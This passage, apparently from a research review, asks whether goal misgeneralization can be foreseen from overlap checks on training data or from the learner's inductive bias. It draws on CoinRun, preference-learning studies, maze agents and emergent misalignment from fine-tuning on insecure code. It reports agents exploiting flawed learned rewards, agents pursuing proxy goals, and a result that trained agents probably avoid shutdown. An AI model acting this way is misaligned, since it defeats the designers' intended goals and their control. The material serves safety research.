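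OverRule's support step can also run on the coin and the end together, with neither as the treatment. For the original levels, it should return a rule such as "(has the coin and is the end) or (has no coin and is not the end)" if the penalties on length are small. A designer would see from this rule that the coin is always at the end. But at a support level of 0.98, OverRule would return the same rule even if 2% of the training levels separated the coin from the end, because it would drop those rare combinations as outliers. A check for goal misgeneralization would need a support level very close to 1, since the rare cases are the ones that distinguish the two goals.

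These verdicts also depend on having two destinations per level. Suppose we counted 100 places in each level and the designers put the coin in one of them at random. The coin's position would then be unrelated to where the level ends, yet every place would have a propensity of 0.01 and fall outside a window of 0.025 to 0.975. Fixed cut-offs only make sense when the treated and untreated groups are both of reasonable size. Karavani and colleagues suggest comparing the treatment rate in each subgroup with the rate in the whole sample, which would solve this problem.

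Effective sample size measures how precisely a quantity can be estimated from noisy data, but CoinRun's rewards have no noise. A single level where the coin is not at the end is enough to calculate how much reward comes from the coin and how much from reaching the end. A reinforcement learner, however, adjusts its behaviour gradually, and at α = 0.1% an agent that always runs right still collects the coin in 999 levels out of 1,000. The effective fraction of 0.004 reflects how rare the corrective evidence is, but the derivation doesn't show how much of that evidence a learner needs.

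## The case for checking the data before training

If no case in a training set separates the intended goal from a proxy goal, as in CoinRun, reward cannot favour either one, and more cases of the same kind will not help. The usual test on held-out data from the same source will not reveal the problem, because a system pursuing either goal would pass. On this view, the fault lies in the data, so designers can look for it before training.

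Most of the evidence comes from preference learning, in which people compare pairs of behaviours or answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train a system to produce whatever the reward model scores highly.

### Goals that fit the same data

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the set of goals that training leaves open. A reward function belongs to this training-compatible goal set if the trained agent takes the best action under that function in every situation it visited during training. For CoinRun, the set includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level. It also includes many others, because swapping the rewards of unvisited situations never removes a function from the set.

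Krakovna and Kramar use this freedom to predict how an agent will behave in a new situation, cut off from everything it saw in training, where it can choose to shut down. Let n be the number of situations the agent could reach and keep returning to. They prove that, if the agent gives enough weight to future reward, at least n times as many compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown as lead it to accept. The agent will therefore probably avoid shutdown if training picks a compatible goal at random. But random choice is a simplifying assumption, and real training may be much more likely to produce some compatible goals than others.

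Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study what unlimited data can reveal about a reward function. They model a data source as a function f that turns a reward function R into data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can separate R₁ from R₂. The ambiguity is harmless if g(R₁) = g(R₂), where g returns the result of using a reward function, such as the best policy. The framework also fits CoinRun, though it is not one of their examples. If f returns the rewards in the original training levels and g returns the best policy once the coin has moved, then a reward for the coin and a reward for the right-hand end give the same output under f but different outputs under g.

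*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) builds on Skalse and colleagues' work to show that preference comparisons completely determine the best policy when people can observe everything relevant, their choices follow a known statistical rule, and the data is unlimited. But a real dataset contains only some of the possible comparisons, and the missing ones can leave the goal ambiguous.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained reward models on simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube had the same colour in every training example of a given task, so the data couldn't separate size from colour. On the task of picking up the larger cube, a standard reward model was right on 98% of held-out comparisons but only 54% once the colours were swapped. To test whether more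 comparisons of the same kind would help, the researchers raised the number per task from 200 to 2,000 in a version with two tasks, and the two baseline methods improved only marginally. Their own method reached 91% on the swapped picking task, but it also learned from a stated reason for each choice, such as "the cube is larger", which supplied information that the comparisons lacked.

More data can also fail to help when the tie is imperfect. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, analyse a simple model in which people's preferences depend only on core features of an answer, such as its accuracy, but answers also differ in spurious features, such as length. Let Δc and Δs be the differences in core and spurious features between the preferred answer and the rejected one. The system can come to rely on length for two reasons:

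- Preferred answers are longer on average, so E[Δs] ≠ 0.
- Differences in length go along with differences in accuracy, so E[Δs·Δc] ≠ 0.

Both quantities are properties of the distribution the comparisons come from, so a larger sample only makes the estimates more precise. Neither condition requires a perfect tie, so a dataset could pass an overlap check and still produce a system that relies on length.

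### High test accuracy, poor behaviour

Held-out tests can miss the problem. If the proxy and the intended goal disagree on a share α of comparisons, a reward model that follows the proxy perfectly gets only that share wrong. With α at 0.1%, it would make about two errors in 1,770 test comparisons. Similarly, agents in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' games earned high returns on non-distinguishing levels under almost every training mix.

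An early systematic study of learned rewards, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), found large failures despite good test scores. The researchers used the known true rewards of simulated tasks to label pairs of trajectories. They trained reward models on these labels, then compared agents trained on the learned rewards with agents trained on the true rewards. In one task, Reacher, a robot arm has to touch a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a patient or scratches an itch on a person's arm.

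| Task | Test accuracy with 52,326 comparisons | Success with 780 / 7,140 / 52,326 comparisons | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 4% / 5% / 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 6% / 44% / 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 0% / 0.3% / 1.3% | 97% |

These failures happened because the agents found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored as excellent, not because the reinforcement learning was weak. In Reacher, for example, the arm folded up and spun very fast. In all three tasks, with the largest dataset, the failed policy earned a higher learned reward than the successful policy trained on the true reward.

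The feeding task is the closest example to a lack of overlap. Most training trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front, where moving the spoon forwards also moved it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward a decrease in the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth. This difference keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the model rewarded the robot for moving the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and even behind it. The training set contained very few trajectories that could have corrected this.

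More data did help in the feeding task, where success rose from 6% to 60%. This is consistent with the argument if the gap was practical rather than structural, since a larger sample would then contain more of the rare trajectories that go past the mouth. Tien and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also found an exception in HalfCheetah, a running task, where the learned reward roughly matched the true one for the two larger datasets. They attribute this to the true reward being simple, since it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was directly available to the reward model.

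Other results from the study suggest that poor coverage was only part of the problem. In the itch-scratching task, the researchers added data, enlarged the reward model and removed irrelevant features, but the robot still failed. Performance improved sharply when they gave the reward model a direct signal for whether a scratch had occurred. In a preliminary experiment, they collected comparisons from the agent's latest behaviour over 50 rounds, which should have filled gaps in the data as the agent reached them. Test error stayed very low, but the agent still performed poorly.

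These failures are related to goal misgeneralization but distinct from it. In CoinRun, the reward was correct throughout and the agent learned the wrong goal from it, whereas Tien and colleagues' agents pursued a reward that was itself wrong. In both studies, good results on familiar cases hid the error.

Benchmarks for reward models have a similar weakness. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares reward models' benchmark scores with how well language models perform after training with them. Low scores roughly predicted poor performance, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good results. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used to train the language model. Comparing the two sets of prompts could reveal this mismatch, which the benchmark score alone cannot show.

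### Preferences as treatments and outcomes

To check text for overlap, we first have to decide what must overlap. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* does this with a causal model. A labeller sees a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and chooses one. The treatment is the whole triple (x, y, y′), and the outcome is the label L, which is 1 if the labeller prefers y and 0 otherwise. Each labeller has a potential outcome L(x; y, y′) for every triple they could have seen, but the data contain labels only for the triples they did see, and a good reward model has to predict the rest.

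The model links preferences to rewards with a standard formula:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

The probability that the first response is preferred is 50% if the two rewards are equal and about 88% if the first reward is higher by 2. This probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so their absolute level can't be inferred from preferences. Adding 10 to the reward for every response to a given prompt would leave all the choices unchanged.

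The three assumptions from the hospital example apply here too, with triples in place of drugs and labels in place of health outcomes. Unconfoundedness fails if, for instance, medical experts ask more specialised questions and also like technical answers more than other users do. Positivity requires every possible triple to have a non-zero chance of appearing.

Positivity cannot realistically hold over exact texts. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word answers, so even a billion comparisons would cover a negligible fraction of them. Most texts in a real dataset appear once, and usually one person judges them. A check for overlap between exact texts would therefore fail on every dataset and could not identify the dangerous ones.

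Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore move the requirement from texts to their underlying features. Let Zx be the relevant features of the prompt, such as its topic or the type of task. Let Z and Z′ be the relevant features of the two responses, such as correctness, tone and length. Two further assumptions then replace positivity over exact texts:

- Latent sufficiency: the reward depends on the texts only through these features. Two responses with the same features, given to prompts with the same features, have the same reward.
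- Latent positivity: every combination of features has a non-zero chance of appearing, so 0 < P(Zx = zx, Z = z, Z′ = z′) < 1 for all values of zx, z and z′.

The prompt's features matter because they can change which response people prefer. For example, the best length for a summary differs from the best length for a story. If a prompt feature added the same amount to every response's reward, it would cancel out of the comparison and the model could ignore it.

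Their Proposition 2 states that, under consistency, unconfoundedness and the two latent assumptions, the expected preference for a triple that nobody has seen is

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | Zx = zx, Z = z, Z′ = z′],

where zx, z and z′ are the features of the new texts. The proof has three steps.

1. By latent sufficiency, the texts affect the preference only through their features, so E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L(zx; z, z′)].
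2. By unconfoundedness, labellers who saw texts with these features would judge them the same way, on average, as labellers who did not. We can therefore restrict the average to those who did, and latent positivity guarantees that there are some.
3. By consistency, their potential outcomes are the labels on record, which gives the right-hand side.

We can predict a preference between two new answers by averaging the labels from old comparisons with the same features. If there are no such comparisons, there is nothing to average and the reward model has to extrapolate.

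The paper gives topic and tone as an example of features that may be too closely correlated. Suppose that prompts are either professional or casual and responses are either formal or informal. With two responses to each prompt, there are eight combinations. If professional prompts always get formal responses and casual prompts always get informal ones, only two of the eight occur. No labeller compares a formal response with an informal one, so the data contain no direct evidence about which tone people prefer. The six missing combinations are like the empty cells in the CoinRun table, even though every text in the dataset may be different.

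Latent positivity is still a demanding requirement. With three yes/no features for the prompt and ten for each of the two responses, there are 2²³ combinations, or about 8.4 million. Tens of thousands of comparisons can cover only a small fraction of these, so a reward model trained on them has to rely on some features having similar effects across many combinations. Someone also has to identify the relevant features, which the proposition assumes are known.

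### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, a well-known dataset of human preferences between an AI assistant's answers, to test the effect of missing overlap. One part of the dataset contains ordinary requests for help, and labellers chose the more helpful answer. The other contains attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and its labels mark the less harmful answer as preferred. The labeller's objective therefore depends entirely on the type of prompt. An earlier research team had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, so that every comparison had a label for each objective.

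This let the researchers vary how closely the labeller's objective was tied to the type of prompt. They defined ρ as the probability that the two match. At ρ = 1, as in the original dataset, helpfulness labels appear only on requests for help and harmlessness labels only on provocations. At ρ = 0.5, the objective is unrelated to the type of prompt. They built six training sets, each with 30,000 comparisons split equally between the two objectives, and ran the training five times on each set. A language model that did not change during the experiment converted the text into numerical representations, and the models learned from these.

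They compared three reward models, all of which received the labeller's objective but not the type of prompt.

- The base model takes the text representation and the objective together and outputs a reward.
- The multihead model first turns the text into a shared set of learned features, then passes these to one of two separate predictors, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.
- The adversarial model adds a network that tries to guess the labeller's objective from the shared features, and it trains those features to make the guess difficult.

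Training the adversarial model minimises L_R − λ·L_adv over the reward model and maximises it over the guessing network. L_R is the error in predicting preferences, L_adv is the error in guessing the objective, and λ, which the researchers set to 1, controls the balance between them. This trains the guessing network to lower L_adv while pushing the reward model to raise it. Since the objective is a stand-in for prompt type in the training data, this should reduce how much the shared features encode prompt type while keeping whatever predicts preferences.

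The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on new comparisons. In mismatched cases, the objective did not fit the type of prompt.

| ρ | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 66.3 |
| 0.6 | 59.6 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 67.3 |
| 0.7 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 67.6 |
| 0.8 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 67.9 |
| 0.9 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 68.4 |
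| 1.0 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 68.4 |

With no overlap (ρ = 1), the models did little better on mismatched cases than the 50% expected from guessing. The task was hard even with full overlap, so the adversarial model lost only about 10 percentage points of accuracy. Another experiment in the same paper, on correlated qualities of answers, showed a similar pattern.

A developer who chose between these training sets using an ordinary held-out test, with the same mix of cases as the training set, would pick the wrong one, the dataset with no overlap. On that test, the adversarial model would score about 65% at ρ = 0.5, the average of its two scores, and 68.4% at ρ = 1.

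The more elaborate models helped only when there were some mismatched cases to learn from. At ρ = 1, where there were none, they did slightly worse than the base model. How much the first few mismatched cases helped depended heavily on the model. Going from none to 10% improved the adversarial model by 5.4 points, more than half of its total improvement between ρ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, but improved the base model by only 1 point.

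The problem that remains at ρ = 1 is a lack of overlap. The paper presents this as a study of confounding, because a labeller's objective affects both the prompts they write and the answers they prefer, but all three models received the objective as an input and could adjust for it. Given the objective C, latent positivity has to hold separately for each objective: 0 < P(Zx = zx, Z = z, Z′ = z′ | C = c) < 1. Counting the comparisons by objective and type of prompt would have shown two empty cells before training.

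### Looking before training

Statisticians already have a version of this advice. In *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis*, Rubin (2008) argues that researchers should plan a study of existing records as if it were an experiment, and should finish the design before they see any outcomes. Checking overlap belongs to this stage because it does not use the outcomes. Rubin warns that researchers will often have to reject a dataset for lack of overlap. Working without the outcomes keeps researchers from adjusting the design until it produces the answer they want.

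In preference learning, the outcomes are the labels. Rubin's argument would therefore let developers check the prompts and responses before labellers judge them, while they are still easy to replace. This extends the argument and is not a published result about reward models.

Researchers have begun to audit preference data for related faults. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that certain stylistic features appear at different rates in the responses people chose and those they rejected, which can lead reward models to rely on these features. Across the features studied, models' preferences conflicted with those of the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Researchers can see this kind of imbalance in the labelled data without training a model, although it is closer to Moya and colleagues' first condition than to an overlap failure.

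*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports tests of an audit on planted faults. One test added a marker to the data and used a criterion that secretly tracked it. The criterion predicted the labels with a score of 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing. Among items with the same marker value, the score fell to 0.50, so the marker accounted for all of the criterion's apparent success. The audit caught this case and wrongly flagged none of 112 genuine quality criteria. But its statistical tests flagged only 6 of 68 known nuisance criteria, and identifying these criteria as a group required a later step that judged what each one measured.

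An audit also has to consider the dataset as a whole. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined HH-RLHF for records that conflict with similar ones. Filters that scored records individually missed more than 99% of one group of these, because each human choice looked normal until the researchers compared it with similar records. Missing overlap is a different fault, but it is also a property of the whole dataset, so inspecting CoinRun's training levels one at a time would not reveal it.

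There is also direct evidence that training data can reveal unexpected effects in advance. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) found that when machine-learning researchers predicted a behaviour that a fine-tuning dataset would induce, they were right 63% of the time. A frontier language model was right 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

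### What a gap leaves open

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that their assumptions are sufficient but not necessary for predicting unseen preferences. Weaker conditions may be enough, especially when the data come from several environments. A failed overlap check therefore means that one guarantee is missing, but it does not prove that the reward model will be wrong.

They also acknowledge that their experiment relied on knowing each labeller's objective, which developers usually can't observe. Without a record of whether each labeller was judging helpfulness or harmlessness, developers can't count the comparisons by objective, so they can't see that two cells are empty. They could ask labellers to explain their choices, or they could infer the objectives from other information. The paper's main recommendation is to collect data through deliberate, controlled variation instead of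 taking whatever users happen to provide.

Even gaps that are easy to detect vary widely in their consequences. In all four of Hwang and colleagues' cube tasks, size and colour were perfectly tied, so an overlap check would have given the same warning for each. After the colour swap, standard reward models given numerical descriptions of the scene were 54% accurate for picking up the larger cube, 99% for pushing it, 83% for placing it and 87% for pulling it. With images, the figures were 17%, 61%, 46% and 5%. A score of 5% on a two-way choice means the model almost always chose the wrong cube, as we would expect if it had learned colour instead of size. The model that scored 99% had evidently learned something that still worked after the swap, although nothing in the training data favoured size over colour.

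Shah and colleagues also accept that, for goal misgeneralization in general, knowing that two goals fit the training data is not enough to predict which one a system will learn.

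## The case for predicting from the learner instead

Missing overlap shows that the training data leave the goal open, but not which goal a system will learn. In Hwang and colleagues' cube tasks, the same gap in the data led to very different results, so something else made the difference. According to the rival view, the difference came from the learner, meaning the model, the training algorithm and any earlier training. On this view, researchers should study the learner to forecast goal misgeneralization, instead of counting empty cells.

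### Inductive bias

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Langosco and colleagues give two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization, varied training and a proxy that later separates from the intended goal. They argue that nearly every realistic task meets both, so the outcome depends mostly on whether the inductive bias of the model and algorithm favours the proxy. They call misgeneralization unavoidable in environments like CoinRun if the learner's biases don't match what the designers wanted.

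"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" says learners are likely to favour proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that give feedback more often. The preference for frequent feedback may explain Keys and Chests, where the agent learned to gather keys although only chests earned reward. The paper compares this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

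An overlap table is symmetric between the two features. In the simplified CoinRun table, we could swap the labels "has the coin" and "is the right-hand end" without changing any of the numbers, so we can't use any statistic computed from that table to predict which feature a learner will follow.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured this kind of bias directly in image classifiers. They built training sets in which several cues, such as colour, shape and size, all predicted the correct label perfectly. They tested the networks on combinations of cues that were missing from training. If a network gives a small blue triangle the label that blue objects had in training, it has learned to classify by colour.

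All three types of network the researchers tried strongly favoured colour. Two of them followed it so completely that their accuracy at labelling by any other cue was 33.3%, which is chance for three labels. The ranking of cues also held across ten random initialisations. The researchers' explanation is that simple cues, meaning those with short descriptions, correspond to far more settings of a network's parameters than complicated ones, so training is more likely to land on them. If that holds generally, a forecaster could rank the goals that fit the data by simplicity.

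### The gem and the line

The same bias seems to appear in a reinforcement learner. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, placing the line at random so that its location gave no clue. When the agent was then offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of the 102 trials in which it could reach the gem without passing through the line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why. They first noticed that the original comparison was uneven because the game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which erased lines about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. They redrew the objects and simplified the maze to remove this difference, then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the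 network's starting weights and the training levels. Most still strongly preferred the gem to the red line.

When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, however, many of the agents chose the line. This is probably because the agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow shows up in both red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. An agent that uses the green channel can detect both the green line and the yellow gem, while one that uses red can easily detect only the gem.

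A further test on plain black backgrounds supported this explanation. Agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and a green line, and that preference accounted for about half of the variation in whether they preferred the gem to the red line (R² = 0.56). The apparent general preference for colour over shape was therefore partly an arbitrary choice of colour channel, which could change with the seed.

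Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Such rare outcomes are a problem for learner-based forecasts as well as for data checks, because even someone who knew the architecture, the algorithm and every rule for generating levels could at best give a probability for a single training run.

### Predictable choices from tied features

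Brown and Young provide the best evidence that such probabilities are worth estimating. Their agents moved through 8×8 mazes in which each cell had a 20% chance of being a wall. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 points for every other step. Episodes ended after 200 steps if the agent had not reached the goal. The 12 possible goals combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring).

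The researchers trained twelve agents on a single goal, then trained copies of them further, each copy on one of eight red or black goals, which gave 96 two-stage agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. For testing, they added the colour green and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran every agent 100 times on each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

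In these 108 training pipelines, only one object was present at a time, and reaching it always earned the reward. An agent trained on a red cross never saw a red object that wasn't a cross, or a cross that wasn't red. Colour and shape were as closely tied as the coin and the right-hand end of the level in CoinRun, so the reward didn't determine whether the agent should choose a blue cross or a red ring.

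The agents nevertheless chose consistently. To measure this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that rates chess players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the agent should reach A first with probability

1/(1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

A lead of 100 points, for example, means a 64% chance of being chosen. One score per object can fit the results only if the choices are roughly consistent, so that an agent preferring A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The researchers fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairings and predicted the rest. Excluding near-ties, they predicted the more frequently chosen object correctly 89.73% of the time.

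Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross mattered most. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least influence, perhaps because the walls were black too.

Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded either. When both goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. After training on a red diamond, further training on a red cross mostly strengthened the preference for red, and the agent valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross did.

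The preference for shape is the opposite of what Scimeca and colleagues found. Brown and Young attribute their result to a known bias of convolutional networks, a common design for processing images. But one of the networks that favoured colour in the earlier study, a ResNet, was also convolutional. Knowing the type of network is evidently not enough to predict the bias, so a forecaster has to measure it on the kinds of objects and images the system will process.

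### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's method for predicting these choices, which they call latent policy gradients, simulates training with a handful of numbers in place of a network with 4.8 million parameters. A list φ describes each object by its features, with ten entries for the four colours and six shapes. An entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 otherwise. The simulation works as follows:

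1. Each object gets a value v = φ·Sw. Here w is a list of ten latent variables that change during training, and S is a 10×10 matrix, the saliency matrix. It controls how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects another.
2. The values determine the predicted choice. With objects a and b in the maze, the probability of reaching a first is e^(v_a) / (1 + e^(v_a) + e^(v_b)). The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither.
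3. Before training, every entry of w has the same starting value, w₀.
4. For the first training stage, the method takes 100 steps that change w in whatever direction most increases J = P + τ·h(P). P is the predicted probability of reaching the training goal, and h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P) is its entropy, which is highest when P is one half. The entropy term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable, and τ sets its strength.
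5. A second stage starts from the w that the first stage produced.
6. The researchers compare the predictions with real agents' choices and adjust S, τ and w₀ to bring them closer. The same 57 fitted numbers serve for all the agents.

With no other object present, the gradient of J with respect to w is (1 − τv)·σ(v)·(1 − σ(v))·Sᵀφ, where σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). It reaches zero when v = 1/τ, so training raises the value of the goal to 1/τ and stops. Other objects gain value too, depending on how similar they are to the goal. If the goal φ gains an amount Δ, another object φ′ gains

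Δ · (φ′·SSᵀφ) / (φ·SSᵀφ).

We can work out an example that Brown and Young did not publish, using their formulas and the published values of S, τ and w₀. Suppose one agent trains on a red cross and another on a red diamond. Each then has to choose between a blue object of its training shape and a red plus.

| | Trained on a red cross | Trained on a red diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the goal's gain that passes to the blue object of the same shape | 63% | 42% |
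| Share that passes to the red plus | 29% | 73% |
| Predicted to reach the blue object first | 57% | 23% |
| Predicted to reach the red plus first | 12% | 48% |
| Predicted to reach neither | 32% | 29% |

The first agent should mostly follow shape and the second mostly colour. An overlap check would give the same result for both training sets, because each pairs one colour with one shape.

To test the method on more varied training, the researchers added 190 agents whose pipelines included a distractor, a second object that gave no reward. They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed choices, which is 0 for a perfect prediction. On pipelines held out from the fitting, the average error was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for guessing that all three outcomes were equally likely. Scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices had an error of 0.092, so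 the method achieved about 78% of the improvement over guessing that direct fitting did.

The method also worked on kinds of pipeline it had not been fitted to. When fitted only to single-stage agents, it had an error of 0.185 on two-stage agents, compared with 0.378 for guessing. On held-out pipelines, a version that used only the last stage had an error of 0.207, much worse than the full method. A version that used all the stages but ignored their order had an error of 0.155, almost as good as the full method, so what these agents had trained on mattered far more than the order.

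Brown and Young also report that the method picked the preferred object correctly 87.71% of the time, or 79.03% excluding episodes where the agent reached neither object. Both figures include the pipelines used for fitting. Overfitting probably explains little of this accuracy, because the method has only 57 adjustable parameters and its error was nearly the same on held-out pipelines.

An early warning needs this kind of forecast, which predicts what the agent will pursue from only a description of the pipeline. But the researchers got the saliency matrix by watching hundreds of trained agents. All of these agents used the same architecture, algorithm and type of maze, and the researchers trained each pipeline with only one seed. A developer with a new kind of learner would have to train and test a set of agents before making the first forecast. The method also needs a list of the features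 that matter, which is easy to write for coloured shapes but much harder for most real tasks.

### The same data with different results

Language models provide a sharper example of the learner's influence. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. If that dataset contains code with security flaws, the model sometimes also gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, a result known as emergent misalignment. Like goal misgeneralization, it raises the question of how behaviour learned on narrow data will extend to new situations, though it is not a clear case of the same problem.

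In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned successive checkpoints of a language model on the same insecure code. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during pre-training, the first phase of training, in which the model learns from a large body of text. They then measured how much probability each fine-tuned checkpoint gave to misaligned answers to general questions. Fine-tuning made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly over the course of pre-training.

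Pre-training loss and scores on common benchmarks were stable across the checkpoints. Other forms of generalization changed just as suddenly. In one test, the answers to the example sums were 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model had to work out the next sum instead of continuing the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 81% after training on 2.17 trillion tokens (pieces of text), 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

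This limits any check that uses only the fine-tuning data. Suppose a dataset makes six out of ten checkpoints more misaligned and the other four safer. A check on the dataset must give the same result for all ten, so it will be wrong about at least four. It could instead give a probability of 60%, which would be accurate on average, but it could not identify which six become more misaligned. A more sophisticated overlap statistic would not help, because its input would still be identical for all ten.

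Differences between models matter too. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two were significantly more misaligned than their copies with both random seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three more showed the effect with only one seed. Larger models were generally more susceptible (r = 0.67), and models that started out better aligned deteriorated more. A forecaster could look up a model's size and initial alignment before fine-tuning began.

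Some properties of a learner are less useful. Wen and colleagues tested whether measures of a model's complexity, calculated from its internal activity and gradients, could identify the checkpoints that generalized well on their prompting tests. The average correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.56, but the researchers had picked the best layer for each measure, and a random baseline chosen the same way reached 0.4. The checkpoints that generalized well included both simple and complex solutions by these measures. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, had more success using a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict its alignment scores afterward, though the activations explained only part of the variation in those scores.

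A defender of data checks could answer that the checkpoints differ only because of the text they have already processed, so the problem is that too little of the data was checked. Two results give this some support. Wen and colleagues found in a small experiment that they could steer one type of generalization by choosing which text to use next in pre-training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that, in an artificial setting, the pre-training mix changed how widely later misalignment spread. For one difficult task, the ratio of this spread to the effect on the trained task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as pre-training included more of the misaligned behaviour.

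The order of training examples can matter as well. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) found that a misleading cue did the most damage to image classifiers if it was highly reliable early in training, while the network was forming its decision rule. But overlap checks usually pool all their cases and ignore the order. Extending a check to cover a model's entire training history, in sequence, would make it close to a forecast about the learner.

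### Where a forecast is needed

Although learners differ, training data can still help predict how they will fail. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether fine-tuning a model on a particular dataset would noticeably increase a given kind of failure, such as deception or sycophancy. Across 17 models and 32 datasets, the dataset explained more of the variation than the model or the type of failure did. Their best forecaster has a language model read the dataset and rate how strongly it encourages misbehaviour, then combines the ratings with how common the failure is and a small adjustment for the model. On new datasets and five stronger models held out for testing, it scored 0.801, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

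This result supports overlap checks less than it may seem to. The study built in large differences between datasets, since some were harmless questions and answers and others were written to cause failures. The forecaster also judges what the examples teach, whereas an overlap check counts the combinations they contain.

Other studies suggest that learners share much of their bias. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three language models to show particular traits and recorded the side effects on other traits. One model's side effects were best predicted by those of the same training in the other models (rank correlation 0.71). Reinforcement learning aimed at the same trait in the same model was a weaker guide to the effects of training on example answers (0.42). The learner's bias therefore seems to depend at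 least as much on the training method as on the model. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) likewise reports that behaviour inside the fine-tuned domain is related to behaviour outside it in largely the same way across model families and sizes. This relationship held when training updated the whole network, but restricting updates to the last few layers could prevent unsafe behaviour from spreading.

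If related learners respond similarly, forecasting from the learner is practical, because developers can run small tests on one system before training another. An overlap check can help them decide what to test by finding cases where no training situation separates the intended goal from a particular proxy, and by identifying the features involved. In those cases, the learner's initial bias toward one or the other decides the outcome. That bias should matter less when training gives plenty of reward for following the intended goal over the proxy.

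The empty cells also show which tests to run. A developer who finds that colour and shape always go together could train a small agent on the same levels, put it in a maze with the missing combinations and see whether it pursues the colour or the shape. Scimeca and colleagues' tests followed this pattern, except that they created the correlations on purpose instead of finding them with a check. None of these studies used an overlap check to choose which learner forecasts to make, so the value of combining the two is still untested.

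The argument has two weak points. Agents can misgeneralize despite some overlap, so a forecast based on the learner would still be needed after the check is passed. And because proxies are so common, the check would save effort only if it could also identify the few gaps worth testing.

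## Whether the proxy can be named and measured in advance

Every overlap check starts from a list of features. For the CoinRun table, someone had to choose the right-hand end of the level as a feature. If the list leaves out the proxy, the check can pass a training set with no situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. If the list includes everything, down to each pixel, the check will fail nearly every training set, including ones that place the coin at random.

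### Proxies missing from the list

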